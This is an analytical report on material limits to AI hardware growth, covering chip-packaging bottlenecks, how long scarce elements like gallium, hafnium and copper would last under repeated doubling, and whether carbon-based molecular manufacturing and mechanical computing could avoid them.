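### What held AI hardware back in 2026

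The best-documented bottleneck was at TSMC. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and other chip designers were still short of chips in July because TSMC lacked capacity for both its most advanced processes and packaging. This packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS, mounts processors and memory stacks side by side on a base that wires them together. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, puts CoWoS capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

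In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said AI demand was straining power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). Other Taiwanese companies warned of bottlenecks in memory, packaging and the laboratory analysis of chip materials (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Taiwan AI firms warn of new supply chain bottlenecks amid demand boom*). Wu (2026) reported in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* that by September the bottleneck for substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the circuit board, was shifting from materials to equipment. One important substrate material is a glass cloth that barely expands when heated. It consists mostly of silicon, aluminium, magnesium and oxygen, which are abundant, so a shortage of it means that too few factories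 are making it.

None of these lists includes an element, although Wei's "upstream suppliers" could include metal refiners. By a rough calculation, if each wafer yields 15 large packages, 130,000 wafers a month are enough for about 23 million accelerators a year. The world's yearly hafnium output would be enough for about 345 million, even at the high estimate of 0.4 grams each, so AI production could double almost four times before it needed all of that hafnium. It could double about four times before data centres and their power supply used all the copper now mined, five times before it needed all the palladium, six for gallium and nine for tin.

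Other buyers want those metals too, so prices would rise well before the last of these doublings. But TSMC's plan covers only one doubling of packaging, and four are enough to reach the limits of current hafnium and copper output. A faster-growing industry would have to expand mines and refineries as well as chip plants.

### How fast an automated industry might double

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a "chip production feedback loop" in which robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them. The chips then help train better AI systems, which design better robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast such a loop could run.

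Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all human work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. The calculation uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A single imaginary industry shows how it works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of the industry's own products, that replacing worn-out machines takes another 10 cents, and that producing the dollar requires one dollar's worth of machines. If nobody consumes anything, 50 cents remain for new machines, so:

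growth rate = (1 − inputs − wear) ÷ machines needed = (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) ÷ 1 = 0.5 a year

At that rate, output doubles in about 1.4 years (0.693 ÷ 0.5). With hundreds of industries, the three numbers become large tables, and the calculation gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds assumptions one by one. The table below converts the growth rates to doubling times.

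| Assumptions, each added to the last | Factories run as in a national emergency | Factories run every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to install, buildings 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 | 1.2 |

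These are top speeds for an economy already devoted to making machines, metals and factories. Binder expects slower growth at first, with the economy's total output taking several years to double and electricity generation about four.

### Why a larger supply buys little time

Suppose an industry uses an amount u of some element in its first period and doubles its use in each period after that. Total use after n periods is u + 2u + 4u and so on, which adds up to u × (2ⁿ − 1). Setting that equal to a supply S gives, for any large supply:

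number of doublings ≈ log₂(S ÷ u)

Ten doublings multiply use by 1,024, so a supply a thousand times as large lasts only about ten more doublings, or ten years if use doubles every year.

The table applies the formula to gallium and copper. One column starts from world production in 2025. The other starts from the AI industry's use alone, which is about 12 tonnes of gallium (half a gram in each of 23 million accelerators) and 1.2 million tonnes of copper for data centres and the power system that serves them.

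| Supply | Tonnes | Doublings, all uses | Doublings, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium in known bauxite | over 1 million | 10 | 16 |
| Gallium in the whole crust | 480 trillion | 39 | 45 |
| Copper reserves | 980 million | 5 | 10 |
| Copper resources, including undiscovered | 5 billion | 8 | 12 |
| Copper in the whole crust | 1,500 trillion | 26 | 30 |

The crust contains almost half a billion times as much gallium as known bauxite does, but using all of it would allow only 29 more doublings. Errors in the resource estimates also make little difference. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts total copper resources at 5 to 6 billion tonnes, and the higher figure allows only about a quarter of a doubling more than the lower one.

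The rate of growth matters far more. The next table shows how long supplies would last if all uses grew together. Here u is the amount used in the first doubling period, so if use doubles every five years, u is five years' output.

| Use doubles every | Copper resources last | Copper in the crust lasts | Gallium in bauxite lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 years | 26 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 14 years | 50 years | 18 years |
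| 5 years | 27 years | 120 years | 39 years |
| 20 years | 71 years | 430 years | 120 years |
| never | 220 years | 65 million years | 1,100 years |

The crust figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. Miners would meet Skinner's mineralogical barrier, where extraction takes far more energy, long before they had processed the crust. Power would also be a problem. If AI companies add 15 to 20 gigawatts of data centres a year and that rate keeps doubling, they will have built about 75 terawatts by the time they have used 5 billion tonnes of copper, which is nearly four times humanity's current rate of energy use. After about five more doublings, waste heat would be a serious problem too.

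Recycling helps a fast-growing industry much less than a slow one. If hardware lasts five years and production doubles every year, the hardware now wearing out was made when production was a thirty-second of its present level. Perfect recycling would then supply about 3 per cent of the metal needed. If production doubled every 20 years, perfect recycling would supply 84 per cent.

Using less of an element per accelerator has the same effect on these dates as finding more of it. Halving the amount allows one more doubling. Replacing four-fifths of a data centre's copper with aluminium allows 2.3 more, and cutting gallium waste from 99 to 90 per cent allows 3.3. An industry could keep doubling its compute without raising its yearly use of an element for as long as its accelerators also did twice as much work per gram of that element after each doubling.

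Efficiency gains don't always keep up with demand. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) models the hardware that AI video services would need. In its main scenario, the number of videos grows 13-fold from 2026 to 2030. The fleet of processors and the depletion of minerals both grow about 44-fold, despite better software and chips, because the videos become longer and sharper. The scenario covers one small service, assumes the demand for it, and starts from only about 73,000 processors. Still, 44-fold growth in four years means doubling about every nine months, which is faster than most of Binder's estimates for the whole economy.

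### Mines, refineries and chips take different times to respond

An element can run short while plenty remains in the ground if demand grows faster than anyone can build mines and plants. The table shows typical delays and how much demand would grow during each if it doubled every year. The chip-factory and lithography times come from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on chips, and the most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

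| Response | Usual time | Demand grows meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium plant at an existing refinery | 12–18 months | 2- to 3-fold |
| EUV machine, from order to delivery | 12–18 months | 2- to 3-fold |
| Chip factory | 2–4 years | 4- to 16-fold |
| New transistor insulator, from working device to product (Intel's hafnium) | 4 years | 16-fold |
| Copper mine, construction only | 2.3 years | 5-fold |
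| Copper mine, from discovery | 17 years | 130,000-fold |

Even if planners foresee demand and start early, an industry that doubles every year and needs two years to build a mine must always have three times its present mining capacity under construction. That equipment produces nothing until the mines open, which slows growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year delay before each new building becomes useful lengthens the doubling time from about 10.5 months to 17. Materials go into a building gradually, so an average delay of two years for the materials corresponds to roughly four years of construction. Delays of that length would slow the industry considerably but not stop it.

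More intelligence would help most with the exploration, studies and legal disputes that take up much of the 17 years needed to develop a copper mine. An AI could analyse geological surveys and write the studies quickly, and robots could drill many test holes at once. Neither can make a court or a neighbouring town agree sooner, though a government that badly wanted the copper might override them. More labour would speed up construction. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months, and notes that Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. Gallium plants might benefit even more, since they are small additions to existing refineries. The main obstacle to building them has been the risk that the price of gallium would fall, which wouldn't matter to an AI-run industry that used the gallium it produced.

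Chipmaking is harder to speed up. The Samsung engineer writes that AI could analyse defects and plan factories much faster, but that a wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps. Engineers don't fully understand how those steps interact, so they have to make real wafers, find the faults and try again, which usually takes one to two years for the most advanced chips. Equipment also needs weeks or months of testing because some faults appear only with time.

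Running more tests at once would help with some of this. Suppose a wafer takes three months to make and a new material needs six rounds of changes, or a year and a half. A factory that tried many more variants in each round might need only three rounds, but those would still take nine months. An AI with enough spare factories could also develop several substitutes before it needed any of them.

The engineer estimates that even with capable humanoid robots, advanced chip production would grow only 17 or 18 per cent a year, up from 14 per cent. Production would then double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3. One reason growth stays this low is that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and can build about 65 a year. (Some passages give that figure per quarter, which is far too high.) The estimate, which the engineer calls a guess, covers only the next two to three years.

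A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* also suspected that chips would hold back the doubling. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could offset long lead times by building a larger chip industry. The commenter replied that this depends on whether enormous spending can expand such a complex industry quickly.

Binder's model can't settle the matter, because it assumes a chip factory takes as long to build as a warehouse. The engineer's estimate also starts with today's equipment makers, while Binder's describes an economy that has already built many more of them. The engineer's estimate therefore seems more reliable for the first few years. If it is right, chip production will double too slowly in that period for scarce elements to become the main limit.

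Another commenter suggested making chips with older processes, which need no EUV machines. This would ease the machine shortage but use more material for the same compute. An A100 made with a 28-nanometre process might need about seven times the silicon area, and more copper to supply the extra electricity it would use. If the use of other elements also rose sevenfold, those elements would run out nearly three doublings sooner.

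### A factory that has to find every element

In 1980 a NASA summer study, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from Moon soil. The engineers asked whether the factory could make everything it needed from local material, a property called "closure". The chemistry appendix, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, notes that industry on Earth commonly uses 84 elements. A lunar factory that extracted all of them would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some are so rare that it would have to process vast amounts of soil. The engineers therefore looked for a design that needed as few elements as possible and arrived at 18.

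Any required element missing from that list would have to come from Earth, and the shipments would have to double as often as the factory did. Freitas and Zachary (1981) proposed a first factory, or "seed", weighing 100 tons. If a thousandth of that were an element the Moon couldn't supply, building the first copy would take 100 kilograms from Earth. After twenty doublings, the factories would weigh about 100 million tons and contain about 100,000 tons of the imported element. Even with unlimited silicon and iron, they could grow no faster than the shipments.

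An AI-run industry on Earth would be in the same position if it controlled everything except, say, gallium refining. It could buy gallium, build its own refinery or redesign its power supplies and lasers. The lunar engineers chose redesign where they could. Their list of high-purity materials for computer chips and solar cells contains only silicon, oxygen, aluminium, phosphorus and boron, and they replaced a platinum catalyst with common iron oxide. Chips of 1980 could be made from so few elements, but a modern accelerator made from only these elements would be far slower.

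### What the growth forecasts leave out

Binder concludes that minerals alone would not stop an automated economy from doubling every year. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even much costlier metals would add little to total costs. The more detailed post estimates how much more capital miners would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew and they turned to poorer ore. Halving the ore's grade doubles the rock they must process and, in this model, roughly doubles the capital they need.

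| Metal | Economy twice as large | 5 times as large | 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Rare earths, limited by dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |
| Platinum-group metals, limited by iridium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Binder finds that these increases barely affect growth. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, the economy's doubling time would lengthen by only about two weeks. Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run short, because building an economy five times as large with present methods would take more oil than exists. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries, or with nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half.

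The table covers only about the first three doublings, by which point copper's ore grade would be close to the mineralogical barrier. It also omits gallium, germanium, indium and hafnium. These metals cost so little in total that they would hardly change a model that measures inputs in dollars. But a shortage of gallium can hold up production of an accelerator that needs only a trace of it, if nothing can replace it. A cost model shows how much a more expensive element would slow growth, but not what would happen if the element were unavailable at any price for two years.

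Balanced growth would ease one difficulty with by-product metals. Today, nobody mines more bauxite because the gallium price has risen. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, metal production's share of output is 11 times what it is now. Aluminium production would probably double along with everything else, and so would the amount of gallium in the ore mined for it. If the economy replaced fossil fuels with nuclear power, reactor builders would need much more purified zirconium, and purifying it would yield more hafnium. Where a by-product still fell short, an automated industry could mine the ore just for that metal. Binder describes doing this for dysprosium, which would require mining and processing 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths.

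*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought essay by Davidson and Hadshar, describes robots that build more robots. A commenter objected that the robots' factories would still depend on energy and materials from outside, and that the prices of both would soar as soon as demand grew. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Higher prices would hurt other buyers before they stopped AI companies, which already spend little on metals compared with chips. They would also give miners a reason to expand. The objection is therefore stronger for the first few years, while new mines and refineries are being built, than for the long run.

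Another commenter, on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as the world now produces would cost more than the entire economy. But most gold goes into jewellery, bars and coins. An accelerator and its share of a server need about 0.19 grams, the amount in roughly 48 tonnes of average rock. Melting that rock would take about 22,000 kilowatt-hours, as much electricity as the accelerator uses in two and a half years. Needing that much energy would give an industry good reason to use less gold.

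## Computers built mostly from carbon

An industry could avoid gold, hafnium and most other scarce elements if it could build its computers almost entirely from carbon. Designs for such computers rely on molecular manufacturing, in which machines would bond small molecules together at chosen points. The technology barely exists. In 2026 a Canadian laboratory used it to write an "X" on silicon with 18 carbon atoms.

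### Structure instead of exotic composition

Chipmakers mostly get different properties by using different elements, but carbon alone can provide several of these properties, depending on how its atoms are arranged. Diamond is an insulator, while graphite conducts. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a tube, and its electrical behaviour depends on the angle of the roll, which is described by two whole numbers, n and m. If n − m is divisible by three, the tube conducts like a metal or nearly so. Otherwise it is a semiconductor. A (10,10) tube and an (11,9) tube are both about 1.36 nanometres wide, but the first could be used as a wire and the second as part of a transistor.

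The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a desktop machine that would turn natural gas, propane or acetylene into products made of "diamondoid" materials, which are stiff and similar to diamond. Most of these materials would need only 12 elements: carbon, hydrogen, silicon, germanium, nitrogen, phosphorus, oxygen, sulphur, fluorine, chlorine, boron and aluminium. Germanium is the only scarce metal among them, and the group lists it as an alternative to silicon.

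Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* made the main technical case for the idea, also expects the raw materials to be common. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler thinks many elements in today's chips are there to suit the manufacturing process. Barrier layers stop neighbouring materials from mixing at high temperatures, and solders combine several metals so that they melt at low temperatures. A factory that assembled chips without heating them might need neither. That would save tin, which is a main ingredient of solder and can run short before copper.

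Drexler rejects the idea of a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object, and says that critics wrongly attributed it to him. He does claim that a nanofactory's products would match or exceed the performance of everything modern industry makes, but this claim doesn't cover which elements they would contain. A nanofactory couldn't make gallium arsenide without gallium, though it might make something else that does the same job.

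### A computer made of links and joints

A computer can do its logic with moving parts instead of electricity. In Drexler's "rod logic", carbon rods slide through channels, and a knob on one rod can block another. Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018) propose a simpler design in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*. It has no sliding parts, only hinges and stiff bars called links.

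Two upright links of equal length, hinged to a base and joined by a bar across the top, form a frame that can lean sideways. The upright position represents 0 and the leaning position represents 1. A "lock" joins two of these frames with a connecting link of the same length as the uprights and initially parallel to them. If one frame leans, the connecting link tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the other frame's uprights, so the other frame jams. At most one frame can therefore be at 1.

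The other component is a "balance", a bar with a hinge at each end and one in the middle. If a lock holds one end still, a push on the middle moves the other end. Locks can therefore steer a push along one path or another.

Each bit uses two links, one that moves to signal 0 and one that moves to signal 1. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1, is enough to build any other logic. With inputs A = 1 and B = 1, it works roughly like this:

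1. Every link starts at 0, so all the locks are free.
2. The links for "A is 1" and "B is 1" move. Each jams the opposite half of its lock.
3. The clock, a regular mechanical push that also powers the machine, presses on the middle of the first balance. A's locks hold one end still, so the push continues along the path for A = 1.
4. At the next balances, B's locks block the path for B = 0, so the push takes the path for B = 1.
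5. The push moves the half of the output lock that stands for 0, which jams the half that stands for 1.
6. The clock pulls back and the output returns to its starting position.

With any other inputs, the push reaches the half of the output lock that stands for 1. Memory uses similar parts. Several clocks take turns so that one cell holds a bit while the next copies it.

The table gives the designers' figures for a molecular lock. They are all calculations, since nobody has built one.

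| Property of one lock | Calculated value |
|---|---|
| Size | 27 × 32 × 7 nanometres |
| Atoms | 87,595 carbon, 33,100 hydrogen |
| Speed | 100 million operations a second |
| Energy lost to friction | about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per operation |
| Peak force from its own motion | under a thousandth of what breaks a carbon–carbon bond |

The friction figure comes from a model of a single joint, and Merkle and colleagues warn that attached links and neighbouring joints could change it. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about 100,000 times as much energy. An ordinary NAND gate erases information because its inputs can't always be recovered from its output. To benefit from the low friction, a computer would need reversible gates, whose inputs can always be recovered. Merkle and colleagues show how to build such a gate from the same parts.

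A lot of logic would need very little carbon. The designers count a balance with two locks as equal to two transistors, so each lock replaces roughly one transistor. An A100 has 54 billion transistors and runs at about 1.4 billion cycles a second, 14 times as fast as the lock. Matching it would therefore take about 760 billion locks, which would weigh 1.4 micrograms and fit in a cube 0.17 millimetres wide. If each lock erased one bit per cycle, the cube would give off at least 0.2 watts, compared with a few hundred for an A100. These figures leave out the clock, dense memory, supports and spare parts, but even a million times as much material would weigh only 1.4 grams.

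That saving depends on the parts being molecular in size. The same mechanism could be made from silicon with existing methods for building tiny machines, but it would be much larger. Merkle and colleagues calculate that a silicon chip 2.8 centimetres square could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. At that density, the equivalent of 54 billion transistors would cover 19,000 square metres, nearly three football pitches.

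### The germanium is in the tools

A lock contains only carbon and hydrogen, but the tools that build it may also need germanium. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) proposed nine molecular tools, made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, for building diamond and nanotubes. Mechanosynthesis means using mechanical force to make chemical bonds at chosen points. In calculations, 65 reaction sequences were enough to build the products, recharge the tools and make new ones.

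Germanium helps because a tool that places carbon has to let go of it. If the tool's bond to the carbon is too strong, pulling the tool away is likely to break something else.

Experiments at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), fit this explanation. The researchers used a small carbon cage topped by a germanium atom, which held a pair of carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. They removed the cap with a voltage, pressed a silicon surface against the exposed carbon with the voltage off, and pulled back. The bond to germanium broke, leaving the carbon pair on the silicon. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts to transfer a single pair. Success rates for three more complicated steps ranged from 84 to 97 per cent.

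A second experiment used bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating and prepared sites that had guided the reaction in the first. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the germanium tool placed its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 attempts. They then tried a tool with carbon in place of the germanium atom. In all 163 attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface and placed no carbon. The researchers attribute the difference to that one atom, although they had also shortened the tool's legs, which may have contributed. Calculated bond energies support their explanation. The carbon pair's bond to the tool is 5.49 electronvolts when the tool atom it bonds to is carbon, and 5.21 when it is germanium.

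Silicon might work in place of germanium. In the same calculations, the bond between carbon and surface silicon has an energy of 5.18 electronvolts, almost the same as the germanium bond. Peng, Freitas and colleagues (2006) simulated silicon, germanium and tin versions of another carbon-placing tool in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the germanium version placed a carbon pair on diamond at room temperature and at 80 kelvin.

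Even if germanium proves essential, a tool uses far less of it than a product that contains it, as long as the tool is reusable. Suppose one germanium atom places one carbon pair at a time and the factory loses the atom after N transfers. A germanium atom weighs three times as much as two carbon atoms, so:

germanium lost per tonne of carbon placed = 3 tonnes ÷ N

The last column of the table assumes germanium output of 140 tonnes a year, the rough estimate for 2025.

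| Transfers per germanium atom | Germanium lost per tonne of carbon | Carbon placed with a year's germanium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 tonnes | 46 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 3 kilograms | 46,000 tonnes |
| 1 million | 3 grams | 46 million tonnes |
| 1 billion | 3 milligrams | 46 billion tonnes |

A product that is 1 per cent germanium needs 10 kilograms of germanium per tonne, however carefully the factory works. The Ottawa experiments are in the first row because the researchers used a fresh tool for each transfer. Each transfer also used up an iodine cap, and iodine is rarer in the crust than germanium. A factory could recover both elements from spent tools, but would do better to recharge the tools, as Freitas and Merkle propose in their 2012 patent, *Positional Diamondoid Mechanosynthesis*.

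A machine that copies itself also has to make a new set of tools for each copy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a molecular assembler with about 195 million carbon atoms, 8.7 million hydrogen atoms, 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms. The silicon and tin are in the tool tips, though the book notes that later work suggests using germanium for both. Freitas and Merkle write that the assembler would need to import these "vitamin" atoms only to build another assembler, not to make products from carbon and hydrogen.

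With 60 germanium atoms, the assembler would be about 1.9 parts per million germanium by mass. A year's germanium production would be enough for about 75 million tonnes of assemblers. The supply would have to double whenever the number of assemblers did, as with the imported parts of the lunar factory. But the crust is about 1.4 parts per million germanium, so even a planet-sized effort would probably run short of carbon first.

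The choice of vitamins has changed over time. A fragment of an older design, reposted by info-nanotechnology (2008) and apparently written by Merkle in the 1990s, called for silicon, tin and at least one transition metal as catalysts. Dropping the transition metal was an improvement, at least in theory. Germanium has remained in use longer, and a simpler tool molecule in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) also has a germanium atom at its centre, along with iodine.

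### Power, cooling and long-distance signals

A carbon computer would still need power, cooling and connections to other machines. Carbon's clearest advantage is in cooling. Diamond conducts heat about five times as well as copper, so it could replace the A100's copper heatsink. A diamond block of the same size would weigh about 510 grams.

Manufacturers can already make diamond without placing individual atoms, but not cheaply enough for a heatsink made from a solid block. The Nanofactory Collaboration puts the cost of large, high-quality stones at around $100 a carat, or about $255,000 for the block. Prices have since fallen, and a heatsink doesn't need gem-quality stone, but a thin diamond layer under an ordinary metal heatsink is more realistic today.

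Drexler expects cooling to be the main limit on large, fast arrays of molecular computers. The cube of locks described above would give off about 0.22 watts from a surface of about 0.17 square millimetres, or about 130 watts per square centimetre, which is similar to the heat given off by the hottest parts of a present-day chip. A kilogram of such cubes packed solid would melt, so a builder would have to spread them out in coolant or use reversible gates.

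Drexler names both nanotubes and copper as possible conductors for the wiring inside chips. Nanotubes are less suitable for power cables, because the best nanotube fibres made so far conduct only about a fifth as well as copper wires of the same thickness, though they weigh far less. Aluminium, which is on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list, is the safer choice for busbars and cables. The clock could also run without rare-earth magnets. One of the drives Merkle and colleagues suggest is a comb actuator, in which a voltage pulls two sets of interlocking silicon fingers together.

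Mechanical signals are too slow to connect distant parts of a computer. A push travels along a diamond rod at the speed of sound, about 17 kilometres per second. In the ten nanoseconds of one clock cycle it covers 0.17 millimetres, just enough to cross the cube. Anything farther away would need electrical or optical connections, and Merkle and colleagues sketch several ways to make them. The output links could change the spacing of a capacitor or tilt a mirror in a beam of light. For input, they suggest comb actuators or piezoelectric crystals, which change shape under a voltage. The most common piezoelectric ceramic contains lead and zirconium, but quartz also works.

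Light sources are harder to make from common elements. Silicon, diamond and silicon carbide all have indirect band gaps, so they emit light poorly. Semiconducting nanotubes have direct gaps, and researchers have made them glow at the wavelengths used in optical fibres, but the nanotubes are still inefficient emitters and there is no practical nanotube laser. A carbon computer might therefore still need indium phosphide lasers, though it would need fewer of them if it packed far more computing into each rack and so had fewer links between racks. The fibres could be made without germanium.

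### Carbon nanotube chips that already exist

Engineers have built processors whose transistors use carbon nanotubes instead of silicon. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the chipmaker Analog Devices reported a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. It ran standard instructions and printed a greeting. In 2024 a group at Peking University reported a chip with 3,000 nanotube transistors that performs the multiplications used in neural networks. It recognised handwritten digits with 88 per cent accuracy. The group's simulations suggested that a version with smaller transistors could run at 850 megahertz. An A100 has nearly four million times as many transistors as the 2019 processor.

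Nanotube computers are hard to build partly because the tubes have to be sorted. Ordinary growth methods produce roughly one metallic nanotube for every two semiconducting ones, and a metallic tube in a transistor can keep the transistor from switching off. The 2019 team chose circuit designs that tolerate more metallic tubes, which lowered the purity they needed from about 99.999999 per cent to 99.99 per cent. A factory that could choose how each tube was rolled wouldn't have to sort them.

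Carbon replaces only the channel, the part of the transistor that switches the current. The table lists other materials that researchers commonly use in nanotube transistors.

| Part | Materials in use | More plentiful option |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts in p-type transistors | palladium, platinum | molybdenum |
| Contacts in n-type transistors | scandium, yttrium, titanium | titanium |
| Gate insulator | often hafnium oxide, as in silicon chips | zirconium or aluminium oxide |
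| Catalyst for growing the tubes | iron, cobalt, nickel | iron |

Efficient logic needs both p-type and n-type transistors, which switch on at opposite voltages. The contact metal affects how easily current enters the carbon nanotube. Palladium suits p-type transistors, and scandium suits n-type ones. Like gallium, scandium is more common in the crust than lead but is refined in small amounts, in scandium's case only a few dozen tonnes a year.

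These metals would add little to the materials a computer already needs. A palladium film 20 nanometres thick over a whole 300-millimetre wafer weighs 17 milligrams. If the factory lost 90 per cent of its palladium and got 30 large processors from each wafer, each processor would need about 6 milligrams. The rest of an A100 contains 200 milligrams of palladium. Switching from silicon to nanotubes would barely reduce the need for the palladium, tin, gold and copper that limit accelerator production today, because most of that metal is in the circuit board, package and heatsink.

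### The dispute over feasibility

The best-known opponent of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon-60. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". His main objection was that a mechanical arm can't place individual atoms freely. Its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too thick to fit around the reaction site and would stick to the atom they were carrying. Drexler replied that his machines would guide reactive molecules into position, much as enzymes do, without needing fingers around every atom.

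A 2006 National Research Council review was less absolute. As the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes it, the committee found no experimental results that could be used to reliably predict whether such systems would work in manufacturing. It also could not predict their error rates, speed or efficiency, and recommended experiments to find out.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which supports diamondoid manufacturing, keeps a long list of unsolved problems titled *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. The list incorporates criticisms by the physicists Philip Moriarty and Richard Jones. Small diamond parts might rearrange themselves during construction. In a typical high-quality vacuum, a stray molecule might spoil an exposed tool tip after about 1,000 seconds. Most of the reactions studied place only carbon and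 hydrogen, though a useful machine might need other elements too.

The Ottawa experiments answer part of Smalley's objection. The tool released its carbon in a predictable place, and the researchers could add a second pair of atoms to the first to make a four-atom chain. But the researchers, who have a commercial interest, worked on silicon, not diamond. They placed the carbon at 4 kelvin and took a new image after each attempt, and they have not yet built a three-dimensional diamond part. The feasibility debate therefore remains open, although a biography of Damian Allis, one of the company's principal scientists, in the blog Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* says that the results resolve it.

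Reliability is probably the biggest gap. Building one molecular lock would take about 44,000 transfers of two carbon atoms each. At a success rate of 93 per cent, the chance of getting even 100 transfers in a row right is less than one in a thousand. To finish 90 per cent of locks without a mistake, a factory would need fewer than about one error in 400,000 transfers. It could accept more errors if it could find and repair them. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward such repair by picking up a stray silicon atom that an earlier reaction had left on the surface.

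### Which scarce elements would return

Some of the designs could work while others fail. The table gives rough expectations for four cases, from the most to the least ambitious.

| What works | Scarce elements still needed |
|---|---|
| Molecular machines and mechanical logic | traces of germanium in tools; perhaps indium in lasers |
| Precise electronics, but no moving parts | the same, plus perhaps contact metals and hafnium |
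| Nanotube transistors made in ordinary factories | nearly everything in a present accelerator |
| Only bulk carbon, such as diamond heatsinks | everything in a present accelerator, but far less copper |

The first two cases are similar. If friction or wear ruled out mechanical logic, a precise factory could still make electronic chips from nanotubes, silicon or silicon carbide. The contacts and insulators would again need other elements, but most of those have plentiful alternatives. Silicon chips with aluminium wiring and silicon dioxide insulators worked for decades, though they were slower than later chips.

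The larger change comes between the second case and the third. Without precise assembly, manufacturers would still join separate chips, boards and cables with solder, plating and connectors, so they would need tin, gold, silver and palladium even if every transistor were carbon. Switching only the heatsink to diamond or aluminium would roughly double the number of accelerators that could be made from the crust's metals before gold ran out. To make many more, a builder would also have to replace the circuit board and its joints, which need no atomic precision but have attracted far less attention than the transistor.

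## Rare elements and carbon after molecular manufacturing

Machines that place single molecules could rearrange atoms easily, but builders using them would still have to mine copper, gold or hafnium. They would also need plenty of carbon, which makes up only a small part of the Earth's crust.

### Freitas's gold refinery

Robert Freitas (2000), who worked on both the lunar factory and the germanium tools, asked in *Tangible Nanomoney* what could serve as money once nanotechnology was mature. He ruled out anything that is valuable only because of how common atoms are arranged, since a one-kilogram desktop factory could print a perfect banknote every second or meet the world's 1995 demand for polished diamonds in 44 days. The Foresight Institute's *What sort of abundance will nanotechnology bring?* points out that making a gram of gold still requires a gram of gold atoms, while a diamond can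 be made from any cheap source of carbon.

To see whether molecular manufacturing would make gold plentiful, Freitas imagined a 10-kilogram refinery that sorts ordinary rock atom by atom. The table shows a check of his calculation.

| Quantity | Freitas's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in rock, by number of atoms (3.1 parts per billion by mass) | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 3 billion |
| Rock sorted per second | 10²⁵ atoms | about 0.35 kg |
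| Power, at 3 megajoules per kilogram of rock | 1 megawatt | 1 megawatt |
| Gold per year | 1 troy ounce | 1.05 troy ounces |
| Rock per year | 16,000 tons | about 10,500 tonnes |
| Electricity per year, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | $900,000 | $877,000 |

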